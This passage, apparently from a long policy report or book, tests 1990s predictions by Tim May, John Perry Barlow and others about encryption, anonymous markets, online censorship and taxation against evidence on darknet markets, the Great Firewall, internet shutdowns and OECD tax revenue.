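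Export controls lasted longer. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies generally sold weaker versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using spare computers at his institute. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread overseas, and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, PGP's supporters published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover.

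Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case set no binding precedent.

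The cypherpunks could fairly claim a victory, but politics had more to do with it than May had allowed. He thought libertarians wasted their energy on elections and should write code instead. The code mattered, since nobody could recall PGP once it was on thousands of computers, but the export rules fell because software companies complained to Congress about lost sales and because Bernstein went to court. The state also kept a useful power through a 1994 law that required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, though the companies did not have to decrypt calls if only the customer held the key.

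### How much people encrypt now

May was right that encryption would become ordinary. According to Google, 30 to 45 per cent of pages opened in its Chrome browser in 2015 used an encrypted connection. The share reached 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020 and has stayed there. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users, so that only the sender and recipient of a message hold the keys. More than three billion people now use the app each month. The push for encryption came partly from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance and partly from companies that needed customers to trust them with card numbers.

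Few of these people are anonymous, though. A WhatsApp account needs a phone number, and the company can tell police whom a user contacted and when, even though it cannot read the messages. A bank's website encrypts the connection so that a customer can prove who they are. Tor, which is closer to what May described, has a few million daily users. Most people wanted what Hughes described, a way to keep strangers out of their dealings. Companies supplied it without the anonymity that May's argument against taxation depends on.

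### Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hydra

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, was the first large market to combine all the elements May had described. Tor hid the site, buyers could use PGP to encrypt their addresses, and customers rated sellers, who traded under false names. The site held payments in escrow in Bitcoin, which supplied the hard-to-trace money May's scheme needed. Its founder, a Texan named Ross Ulbricht, ran it as "Dread Pirate Roberts". Rita Zajácz, in *Silk Road*, described the site as a work of anarcho-capitalist resistance to the state as well as a business.

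Global Financial Integrity, an American research group, estimated the world's drug trade at between $426 billion and $652 billion in 2014. The last column below uses the lower figure, which makes the anonymous markets' share of the trade look larger.

| Market | Turnover | How it closed | Yearly sales as a share of the world drug trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2011–2013 | About $184 million in all, by the prosecutors' count | The FBI arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library | About 0.02% |
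| AlphaBay, 2014–2017 | $600,000 to $800,000 a day near the end | Thai police arrested its founder, Alexandre Cazes, in Bangkok | At most 0.07% |
| Hydra, 2015–2022 | About €1.2 billion in 2020 | German police seized its servers | About 0.3% |

AlphaBay and Hydra also sold stolen data and other illegal goods and services, so their shares of the drug trade were somewhat smaller than these figures. The United Nations drugs office reached a similar result for a narrower region, the United States and the European Union. It estimated that the main darknet markets, which can be reached only through networks such as Tor, accounted for about 0.2 per cent of retail drug sales there.

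Hydra is the best evidence for May's prediction. It served mainly Russia and its neighbours, where it had about 17 million customer accounts, so its share of the Russian drug trade must have been far above 0.3 per cent. Its sellers avoided the post by having couriers bury packets in parks or hide them behind pipes, and buyers received the coordinates. Hydra lasted about seven years, longer than either of the others, until police in Germany, where its servers were, shut it down. Russian authorities had left it running, and a Moscow court gave its organiser a life sentence only in December 2024. Weak policing probably did more than encryption to keep Hydra running for so long.

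Governments can shut any particular darknet market, but so far they have been unable to stop people from opening new ones. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that darknet markets took in about $3 billion in 2021, half that in 2022 after the market Hydra closed, and about $2 billion in 2024.

### Why encryption did not protect them

Investigators did not need to break the cryptography in any of these cases. The simplest reason is that drugs are physical objects. In 2011, customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport began finding ecstasy pills in envelopes from Silk Road sellers, which led Homeland Security agent Jared Der-Yeghiayan to investigate the site. In 2013, border officers opened a parcel from Canada addressed to Ulbricht's home and found nine fake identity cards, all with his photograph.

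People also make mistakes, and records of them stay online. In January 2011 someone using the name "altoid" recommended Silk Road on two public forums. Months later "altoid" advertised for a programmer and gave an email address containing Ulbricht's full name. A tax investigator, Gary Alford, found the posts with a Google search. Cazes made nearly the same error at AlphaBay, whose early welcome emails to new users included his personal Hotmail address.

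Ulbricht and Cazes both encrypted their laptops, so police planned the arrests to seize the computers while they were unlocked. In a library, two agents staged a quarrel to distract Ulbricht while a third took his open laptop. Another agent, Der-Yeghiayan, had taken over the account of one of Ulbricht's staff and was chatting with him online at the time. In Bangkok, police drove a car into Cazes's gate, and he came out, leaving his computer unlocked.

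Police can also run the service themselves. Two weeks before the AlphaBay arrest, Dutch police secretly took over a rival market, Hansa, and ran it for 27 days while AlphaBay's customers moved there. Many buyers relied on Hansa to encrypt their addresses, so the police changed the site's code to save each address before encrypting it. They collected about 10,000 addresses of foreign buyers.

Criminals who bought special phones fared no better. EncroChat sold encrypted handsets to about 60,000 people, many of them in organised crime. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators used the company's servers to put software on the handsets that copied messages from the devices, where they were readable. By 2023 police had made more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI controlled another phone network, ANOM, from the start. Its app secretly attached a key to every message so that police could read it, and criminals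 distributed about 12,000 of the phones to one another on personal recommendation. Demand for ANOM rose sharply after police broke into a third network, Sky ECC, in March 2021. Police arrested more than 800 people that June.

ANOM counts against the part of May's theory about reputation. As he described, trusted people vouched for a product whose maker they did not know, but the product was the FBI's phone, and their word helped it spread to more than a hundred countries. Ulbricht had a similar experience with the market for killings that May had foreseen. The judge who sentenced him found that he had paid for several murders, but there is no evidence that anyone died, and one of the supposed killers was an undercover federal agent.

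May had foreseen part of this. *The Cyphernomicon* acknowledges that an opponent can get a key by bribery or burglary, and quotes another cypherpunk, Mike McNally, who warned that members of secret groups could still betray one another. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010 and sent them to WikiLeaks, whose founder, Julian Assange, had been on the cypherpunks' mailing list. The army identified Manning because she confided in a stranger online, who reported her. The documents still stayed public, and this is one of May's better predictions, because secrets, unlike physical goods, can be delivered entirely over a network.

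Stolen data and extortion fit his theory for the same reason. Ransomware gangs hide behind Tor and take payment in cryptocurrency, and Chainalysis counted more than $800 million in payments to them in 2024. Encryption protects them best when a state declines to pursue them, and the most successful gangs operate from countries that rarely extradite their citizens.

### Access demands in 2025 and 2026

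Most people now get their encryption from a few large companies, so governments that want access to encrypted data make demands of those companies. An important recent case concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open the data even under a court order. Early in 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring the company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

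The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and in August 2025 she announced that Britain had dropped its demand. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported a new notice, this time limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* (2025) describes the case that the campaign group brought with Liberty and others. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's refusal to confirm or deny that a notice existed. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that should take place in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, two days after the ruling, users outside Britain could still turn the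 feature on.

A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world should be no different. This argument is strong on what investigators should be allowed to see but weaker on how they get it, because a search warrant gives access to one house, while a thief who steals a company's keys could reach everyone's data. A careful criminal can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them, so the main people who lost protection were ordinary users who would have relied on Apple.

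In the European Union the dispute is about scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have covered end-to-end encrypted services, which could have complied only by checking messages on the user's own device. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control". In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*), though critics said companies would still be under pressure to scan voluntarily under the new text. An interim law adopted in July 2026 lets providers scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, but apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt (Euronews, 2026, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*).

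Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, but they still disagree about unencrypted ones. Talks at the end of September failed on that point, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that the Parliament wants searches to target particular suspects and look only for known images, while at least nine governments want providers to be free to look for new images and for adults grooming children as well. The next round is due on 8 December 2026.

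The same article describes tougher rules in Asia. India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message in serious cases, and China's counter-terrorism law requires internet providers to help the authorities with decryption. Britain removed one form of strong encryption from millions of people with a single notice to one company, so May was too quick to say that only a police state could limit such encryption.

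### May's claims against the four tests

| What May predicted | Did the technology arrive? | Did many people use it as predicted? | Did the state lose the power? | By 1998? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that outsiders cannot read | Yes | Yes, though mostly through a few large firms | Partly: police lost the easy wiretap but kept records of contacts, and can seize or hack devices | No, mass use came after 2015 |
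| Parties nobody can trace | Mostly | No, a few million use Tor | No, except where a gang's home state leaves it alone | No |
| Anonymous markets that run on reputation | Yes, from 2011 | No, well under 1% of the drug trade | No for drugs, partly for stolen data and extortion | No |
| Free trade in national secrets | Yes | It took only a few people | Partly: governments caught some leakers but could not recall the documents | No |
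| Near-collapse of taxation | Only in part | No | No, rich countries still tax at least as large a share of income as in 1988 | No |

May could object to the column on use, since he wrote in *The Cyphernomicon* that crypto anarchy need not be popular because a small minority can have a large effect, as currency speculators do. Small groups have had such an effect through leaks and ransomware. But his forecast about tax required either a great many people to hide their income or a revolt by those who could not, and in his 1993 posts he expected that perhaps a majority of Americans and Europeans would take part. Encrypted messaging arrived about twenty years later than he forecast. Delay is a much weaker explanation for anonymous markets, which have existed since 2011 and were smaller in 2024 than in 2021.

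May was also disappointed, but for a different reason. In October 2018, two months before he died, he told the website CoinDesk that social media companies had helped to "build the machinery of the Dossier Society", in which others can monitor and sell people's personal information. The New York Times' *Timothy C. May, Early Advocate of Internet Privacy, Dies at 66* (2018) quotes his verdict on the whole project: "I cannot give a ringing endorsement to where we are."

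## Borderless networks and the control of speech

May and Hughes wanted to hide messages from governments. Other writers of the 1990s thought most speech did not need to be hidden, because a government could do little about a web page stored on a computer in another country. They expected people to publish openly and national speech laws to stop mattering.

### The forecast at its strongest

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, replied from Davos the next day. In his covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that the law set a $250,000 penalty for swearing. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), he told governments "You have no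 sovereignty where we gather" and said they had no means of enforcement worth fearing. He accused seven countries, including China, France and the United States, of putting up guard posts at the frontier, and predicted that these would hold only "for a small time".

The indecency rules lasted 16 months. Barlow's side defeated them through the state's own courts when the US Supreme Court ruled in June 1997 that they violated the First Amendment.

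John Gilmore, a co-founder of both the cypherpunks and Barlow's foundation, had already argued in engineering terms that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. Routers do send data by another path when a link fails, but only if another path exists. There may be none in a country where a few licensed carriers own every link abroad.

The lawyers' version was the most careful. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, gave four reasons why law follows territory. A government has physical power over the people inside its borders, the effects of an act mostly fall nearby, the people affected can consent to the rules, and a border, like a signpost, gives notice that the rules are about to change. They argued that the internet undermines all four, because a page on a computer in Ohio appears in Paris and Singapore at the same moment, which gives every government an equally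 weak claim to regulate it. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with a border made of screens and passwords. Those who ran each online service would write its rules, and users who disliked them could leave.

In March 2000, while asking Congress to approve permanent normal trade with China, Clinton wished China luck in cracking down on the internet and compared the effort to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall" (Clinton, 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). His stronger argument was about private firms, which were replacing the state housing, factories and newspapers that Chinese citizens had once relied on. Clinton expected this to leave the Communist Party with fewer ways to control people. He conceded that trade would not guarantee political reform, but said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably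 go hand in hand". China had about 9 million internet addresses when he spoke and now has more than 1.1 billion internet users. It has some of the world's largest technology companies, but the Party still decides what people may publish.

Hopes rose again with the Arab uprisings. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, had popularised the phrase "liberation technology" in 2010. In Egypt, Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing manager, ran a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death. The page helped to call the protests of 25 January 2011, and Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later. Ghonim told CNN that anyone who wanted to liberate a society should just give it the internet. Vesteinsson and Baker, in *Freedom on the Net 2025*, recall that such optimism was widespread in 2011, when the American democracy group Freedom House launched its yearly index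 of internet freedom. Egypt's army overthrew the country's elected president in 2013, and by the end of 2015 Ghonim was saying publicly that he had been wrong.

### Firms that governments can reach

The best early reply came from the American law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called Johnson, Post and others "regulation skeptics" in *Against Cyberanarchy*. He argued that an online transaction still has a person at each end, each living under some government. Courts already handled libels, frauds and sales that crossed borders. A state usually cannot punish a foreigner who has no property there, but it can punish its own residents and any firm with local staff or a local bank account. It also does not need to catch everyone, because laws mostly work by making an activity less attractive.

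A French case tested this in 2000. Yahoo's American auction site, which anyone in France could open, listed more than a thousand Nazi objects, and French law forbids displaying them for sale. Two French groups sued. Yahoo answered that its computers were in California and that it could not tell which visitors were French, which was Johnson and Post's point about notice. But it was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez asked three experts, including Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols, whether Yahoo could identify French visitors. They estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of them from their network addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked visitors of uncertain origin to state their nationality.

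Gomez gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo removed the objects in January 2001 but denied that the order was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. It won at first, but an appeals court threw the case out in 2006. Ben Laurie, another of the experts, published an apology for his part because, as he correctly said, users could easily get round the filter. Goldsmith could reply that a law still works if the filter stops most people.

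Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a fellow law professor, turned this into a general account in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that governments seldom need to find the speaker or the reader, because they can give orders to intermediaries such as internet providers, search engines and payment companies. They added that users themselves wanted borders, since people prefer pages in their own language and goods they can have delivered. Their discussion of eBay also bears on May's hopes for reputation. The site first relied on buyers and sellers to rate one another, but it came to depend on a large security staff and the police, because professional fraudsters did not care about bad ratings.

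Yahoo's conduct in China is an extreme example of the method. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the censors' instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the police his account details, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Barlow defended his forecast to the end. In Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, his best example is that courts could close Napster and Megaupload, but BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, had thrived despite Hollywood. The point is fair, and it also fits Goldsmith and Wu's account, since Napster and Megaupload were companies with offices, while nobody has to operate BitTorrent.

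### Software as a kind of law

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, disputed the assumption, shared by Barlow, Johnson and Post, that the internet has a fixed nature. *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) describes how law, social norms, prices and architecture constrain what people do. A speed bump, for example, is architecture that slows drivers without a policeman. Online, the architecture is software, which people can rewrite. In 1995 it was hard to find out an internet user's identity, location or age, but only because the designers had left those functions out. Lessig expected businesses to add them to learn about their customers, and governments to use or require them.

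Age checks are close to what he described. Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, and by March 2026 the platforms had removed about 5 million accounts. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, found that policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries examined had proposed, passed or begun enforcing such rules. The checks estimate a user's age from a face scan, an identity document or past behaviour. They often fail to keep children out. In one early Australian survey, 85 per cent of under-16s said they were still using social media.

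A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 is more worrying because it would run every check through the government's identity portal. This would in effect tie each account to a legal name, in a country that regularly jails people for what they post.

Code can also work against governments, as end-to-end encryption does. Under Lessig's theory, whoever controls the software has a form of power that Barlow overlooked, but the theory does not predict which side will win.

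### How China filters its border

On 1 February 1996, about a week before Barlow's declaration, China's State Council ordered that all internet traffic to and from other countries use gateways provided by the telecommunications ministry. This gave the government a chokepoint, a place in a network that most traffic must pass, so that whoever controls it can watch or block the rest. The filtering system that grew up there, which outsiders call the Great Firewall, uses several methods:

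1. **False addresses.** When someone in Shanghai looks up a banned site, equipment at the border sends back a wrong address before the right one arrives.
2. **Dropped traffic.** Routers discard any data sent to addresses on a blacklist.
3. **Forged hang-ups.** The system reads the unencrypted part of a connection, which usually includes the site's name. If the name is banned, it sends both computers a fake message telling them to disconnect. In 2006 Richard Clayton, Steven Murdoch and Robert Watson, at Cambridge, showed that the connection survived if both computers ignored these messages.
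4. **Guessing at disguises.** Some tools for evading the firewall encrypt everything they send, so that the data look random. In random data, an average of four of the eight bits in each byte are ones. Mingshi Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that the system let a connection through if its first packet averaged 3.4 or fewer, or 4.6 or more, or looked like ordinary text or a familiar protocol. It blocked many of the others.

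The same researchers estimate that the last method would also block about 0.6 per cent of innocent connections. The censors seem to have limited the damage by applying it only to about a quarter of connections to certain foreign data centres. Encryption still keeps the message secret, but in this case it also makes the sender easier to detect.

Other governments have copied the chokepoint. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every provider to send its foreign traffic through one newly nationalised company, Vesteinsson reports. Russia began with thousands of separate networks. Each provider there carries out the state's blocking orders itself, so the results vary from one network to the next, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

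### Inconvenience and distraction

People have always been able to get around the firewall, and millions of Chinese people do so with a VPN, a service that carries their traffic abroad inside an encrypted connection. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, explained in *Censored* (2018) why this matters so little. She distinguished three methods of censorship: fear, friction and flooding. Fear, the threat of punishment, works on journalists and activists, but a government cannot jail everyone, and obvious threats draw attention to what it wants to hide. Friction makes information slow, expensive or hard to find. Flooding buries it under other material. Most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a slow page or a missing search result is enough to send them elsewhere, often without their noticing the censorship.

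Flooding is the easiest of the three to document because emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China, were leaked. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed the emails and identified nearly 44,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary users. They estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year nationally. The posts rarely argued with critics. They praised the country and its revolutionary heroes, and they came in bursts when protest seemed likely.

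Censorship can also backfire when it adds too much friction at once. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that about half of Instagram's Chinese users stopped using it, but that VPN downloads jumped overnight. The VPNs also gave people who had only wanted Instagram back access to other blocked sites, and many joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Roberts's theory predicts this, since friction works best on people who have not yet formed a habit.

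King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 and later checked which had disappeared. About 13 per cent had. Posts that criticised the government or its leaders were no more likely to disappear than posts that supported it. Censors targeted posts connected with crowds and protests, even when those posts supported the government.

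The same three researchers tested this with an experiment (2014). They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts at random times, some about events involving collective action and some about other events. Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored. The usual interpretation is that complaints help leaders in Beijing learn which local officials are unpopular, while organised crowds threaten the leaders themselves.

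Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) disputed part of this. They found that much of the surviving criticism in the 2011 data came from periods when the government had invited comments on a policy, and that censorship of criticism looked stronger when they excluded those posts. The data also predate September 2013, when China's courts made a false "rumour" punishable by up to three years in prison if 500 people shared it or 5,000 viewed it. The space for criticism has narrowed a good deal since then.

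### Free access for Beijing students

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) ran the most direct test of the idea that people who get an open internet will use it to inform themselves. Starting in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. One group got nothing, a second got a free tool for getting past the firewall, and a third got the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news, including small payments for answering quiz questions whose answers were on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*.

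The tool alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students given only the tool never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. The encouraged students, however, kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23 per cent paid to renew the tool when the free subscription ended. They knew more about censored events, trusted the government less, and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed a little of what they had learned on to their roommates.

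Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model of how news spreads and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens got open access. The students attended good universities and were probably more curious than most people, which strengthens the finding that access alone does little. The change of opinion among encouraged readers is weaker evidence about politics because it comes from surveys and stated plans, but it suggests that the censors are right to care what people read.

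In his Jell-O remark, Clinton assumed that people would try to get around censorship. Most people in China did not, so the government could concentrate on the few who did.

### Shutdowns and how to count them

A government without China's filters can still shut off internet and phone service by ordering companies to cut it. The digital rights group Access Now (2018) noted that the companies nearly always comply. During protests in Togo in 2025, the authorities slowed the internet until it was unusable from nine in the morning until midnight for more than two months.

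*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for Access Now, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict accounted for 125 shutdowns and protests or political instability for 64. In 2016, 28 countries were affected, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Some of the growth probably reflects better detection, since Access Now combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and its network of partners has grown from about 70 groups to more than 366.

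The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, also defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption that makes communications inaccessible or effectively unusable, including the blocking of a single major app. But Internet Society (2026) generally asks for more specific technical data before it lists an event. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists 916 shutdowns in seven years, while Access Now's figures for the last three years alone total 906. The two bodies also divide events differently. Access Now treats each exam period as one shutdown, so it counted 36 nationwide and 16 regional cuts in Iraq, all meant to stop cheating, as six. It lists 11 exam shutdowns for 2025, and the Internet Society lists 59.

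About 71 per cent of the shutdowns in the Internet Society's data lasted a day or less. Long ones are rare, partly because they hurt the country's own economy, but Iran has now imposed two. Vesteinsson describes a near-total shutdown of 20 days in January 2026, while security forces killed thousands of protesters, and another of about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February. By May, companies were selling "Internet Pro", a connection to the outside world at five times the usual price, to customers who agreed to surveillance. Iran also jammed satellite internet signals.

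Freedom House uses a broader measure. Its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions in three groups: obstacles to access, limits on content, and violations of users' rights. Countries score from 0 to 100, and 70 or more counts as Free. In the October 2026 edition, scores fell in 16 of 38 countries and rose in 8. It was the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. The United States scored 73. Radio Farda (2026), an American-funded Persian broadcaster, reported that Iran fell from 13 to 9.

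These scores are judgments, and the process behind them has become less thorough. Freedom House lost much of its American government funding in 2025. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72 countries, and the 2026 edition dropped 34 of them. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, explain that staff now write the country summaries and consult outside experts on only some of them. They also report the edition's finding that 9.1 per cent of internet users live in Free countries, but that share depends on which countries the index covers, so it is a poor guide to the trend.

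An older complaint is that the index is biased. *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, called the index polemical and objected that its method marks down countries like the United States. The objection has some force for scores near the top of the scale but hardly matters for Iran's.

### Where access did weaken governments

The evidence so far comes mostly from states that censor heavily. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) also studied the rest of the world, combining Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries, taken between 2008 and 2017, with maps of 3G mobile internet coverage. They compared changes within the same region over time. As a check, they used lightning, which raises the cost of running mobile networks and so delays them for reasons unrelated to politics.

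Government approval fell by several percentage points in regions that went from no 3G coverage to full coverage. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and was stronger where it censored newspapers and television. People with 3G also became more likely to think their government corrupt after a real scandal, such as the Panama Papers. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

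This is the best evidence that Barlow and Clinton were partly right, because it shows that open networks do make life harder for the people in office. But the winners in Europe included nationalist parties that wanted stronger borders, so falling trust did not lead voters away from the nation state.

Networks also help people to gather. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied how VK, Russia's largest social network, affected the country's protests of December 2011. To isolate its effect, they used the home towns of students who had been at university with VK's founder, where the network had spread early by chance. A 10 per cent increase in VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have increased protest by helping critics to coordinate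 rather than by creating more critics.

The Russian state then acted against the intermediary, VK. Its founder, Pavel Durov, lost his post in 2014 after refusing to hand over data on Ukrainian protesters, and the company later passed to owners close to the Kremlin. VK is now on the official list of services that Russian internet providers must keep available during an internet shutdown.

Shutdowns can also make protests worse. Egypt cut off nearly all its internet on 28 January 2011, for about five days. Navid Hassanpour (2014) found that protests in Cairo, which had centred on Tahrir Square, broke out in many more places that day, perhaps because people had to go outside to learn what was happening. Kenya's government cut connections for about seven hours during tax protests in June 2024, and the president abandoned the tax bill the next day. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media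 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Like China's block on Instagram, the ban took away something millions of people used every day. Young people already angry about corruption filled the streets, police killed many of them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban.

Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh shut down the internet during the student uprising of 2024 but still fell that August. Freedom House has recorded its largest improvement in Bangladesh two years running, and the year to May 2026 was the country's first without a shutdown since 2016. Some repression has continued under the new authorities, who barred Hasina's party from the February 2026 election. By May, more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, most of them over coverage that seemed too favourable to her.

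## Encrypted commerce and the power to tax

Governments can tolerate a lot of hostile speech, but they cannot operate without revenue. In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that governments would lose 50 to 70 per cent of their capacity to tax, because people would encrypt their online transactions, which would soon be "almost impossible for tax collectors to capture". They expected much of the world's commerce to move online after 2000, and this untaxed "cybereconomy" to be the largest economy in the world by the 2010s.

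Their argument has three steps:

1. **Income becomes mobile.** Anyone with a laptop and a satellite link can earn a high income without living in a high-tax country.
2. **Income becomes invisible.** Encryption hides transactions from the tax authorities.
3. **Governments compete on price.** They can no longer charge people more than their services are worth to those who pay, because the best taxpayers would leave.

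Either of the first two steps could cause the third. A government loses revenue when people emigrate, even if it can see everything they earn, and when residents hide their income.

### Tax revenue since 1997

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, measures tax as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Its *Tax levels and tax structures, 1965-2003* gives an average of 36.3 per cent for 1997, and its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives 34.1 per cent for 2024.

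The two figures are not comparable, so the small difference between them does not show a fall. Eight countries have joined since the older figures came out, most of them with fairly low taxes, and statisticians have revised many countries' GDP upwards. The average for 2000 is 37.1 per cent in the older publication and 32.9 per cent in the newer one. Turkey's ratio for that year was revised from 32.3 to 23.5 per cent. In the newer series, the average reached a then-record 33.0 per cent in 1999, so it cannot have been higher in 1997.

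| Series | Average in 1997 | After a 50% fall | After a 70% fall | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, 38 countries | At most 33.0% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 34.1% |
| Older, 29 countries | 36.3% | 18.2% | 10.9% | About 35.2% for the same countries, on newer GDP figures |

The 34.1 per cent average is the highest on record, though it is provisional. Even the milder version of the forecast would have left the average rich country with a lower ratio than Mexico, whose 18.3 per cent was the lowest in the OECD in 2024. The harsher version would have put it below the average for low-income countries, which is 13 per cent according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, published in September 2026.

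No single country came close to the forecast either. In the newer series, 27 of the 38 members collected a larger share of GDP in tax in the latest year than in 2000. Ireland's share fell the most, from 30.8 to 21.7 per cent, largely because its measured GDP jumped in 2015, when multinational companies moved valuable patents and other assets there.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote about the capacity to tax, which is not quite the same as revenue, because a government with less capacity might keep its revenue up for a while by raising rates. But OECD figures show that most members have cut their personal and corporate income tax rates substantially since the mid-1980s, often making up the money by abolishing tax reliefs. They did come to rely more on social security contributions and value added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. The record in 2024 was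 driven, according to the OECD (2025), by higher receipts from taxes on labour, the tax base that Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments to lose.

### People who could leave

The technology for the first step arrived, and a programmer in Thailand can now work for a company in California. Since 2020 many office workers have done at least part of their jobs from home. But few people have used this freedom to move to another country. The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, up from 2.9 per cent in 1990.

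Rich people are not especially mobile. The sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) studied the tax returns of Americans who earned at least $1 million in any year from 1999 to 2011. About 2.4 per cent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population. Moving between states is easier than moving between countries, since an American needs no visa to leave California, which had a top income tax rate of about 10 per cent for most of that period, for Florida, which has no income tax. Most top earners were working, and many had spouses, children and businesses that tied them to a place.

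Working online also does little to change where someone owes tax. Most rich countries tax their residents on worldwide income, and commonly treat a person who spends 183 days a year there as a resident. To escape, people have to move abroad, and some countries tax the increase in value of their shares when they leave. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

### Why employers matter more than encryption

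Tax evasion was a puzzle for economists long before the internet. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled it as a gamble. Let t be the tax on a dollar of income, p the chance that the authorities catch someone who hides that dollar, and f the fine as a multiple of the tax. The cheat gains t with probability 1 − p and loses f·t with probability p, so cheating pays on average when

p < 1/(1 + f)

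If the fine equals the tax evaded (f = 1), cheating saves money on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than 1 per cent of individual returns. If audits were the only risk, almost everyone would gain by cheating, with or without encryption. Yet most people in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe.

Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) explained why with an experiment run with the Danish tax authority. They took a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and inspectors thoroughly audited the 2006 returns of half of them without warning. People had hidden only about 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the authority, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party had reported.

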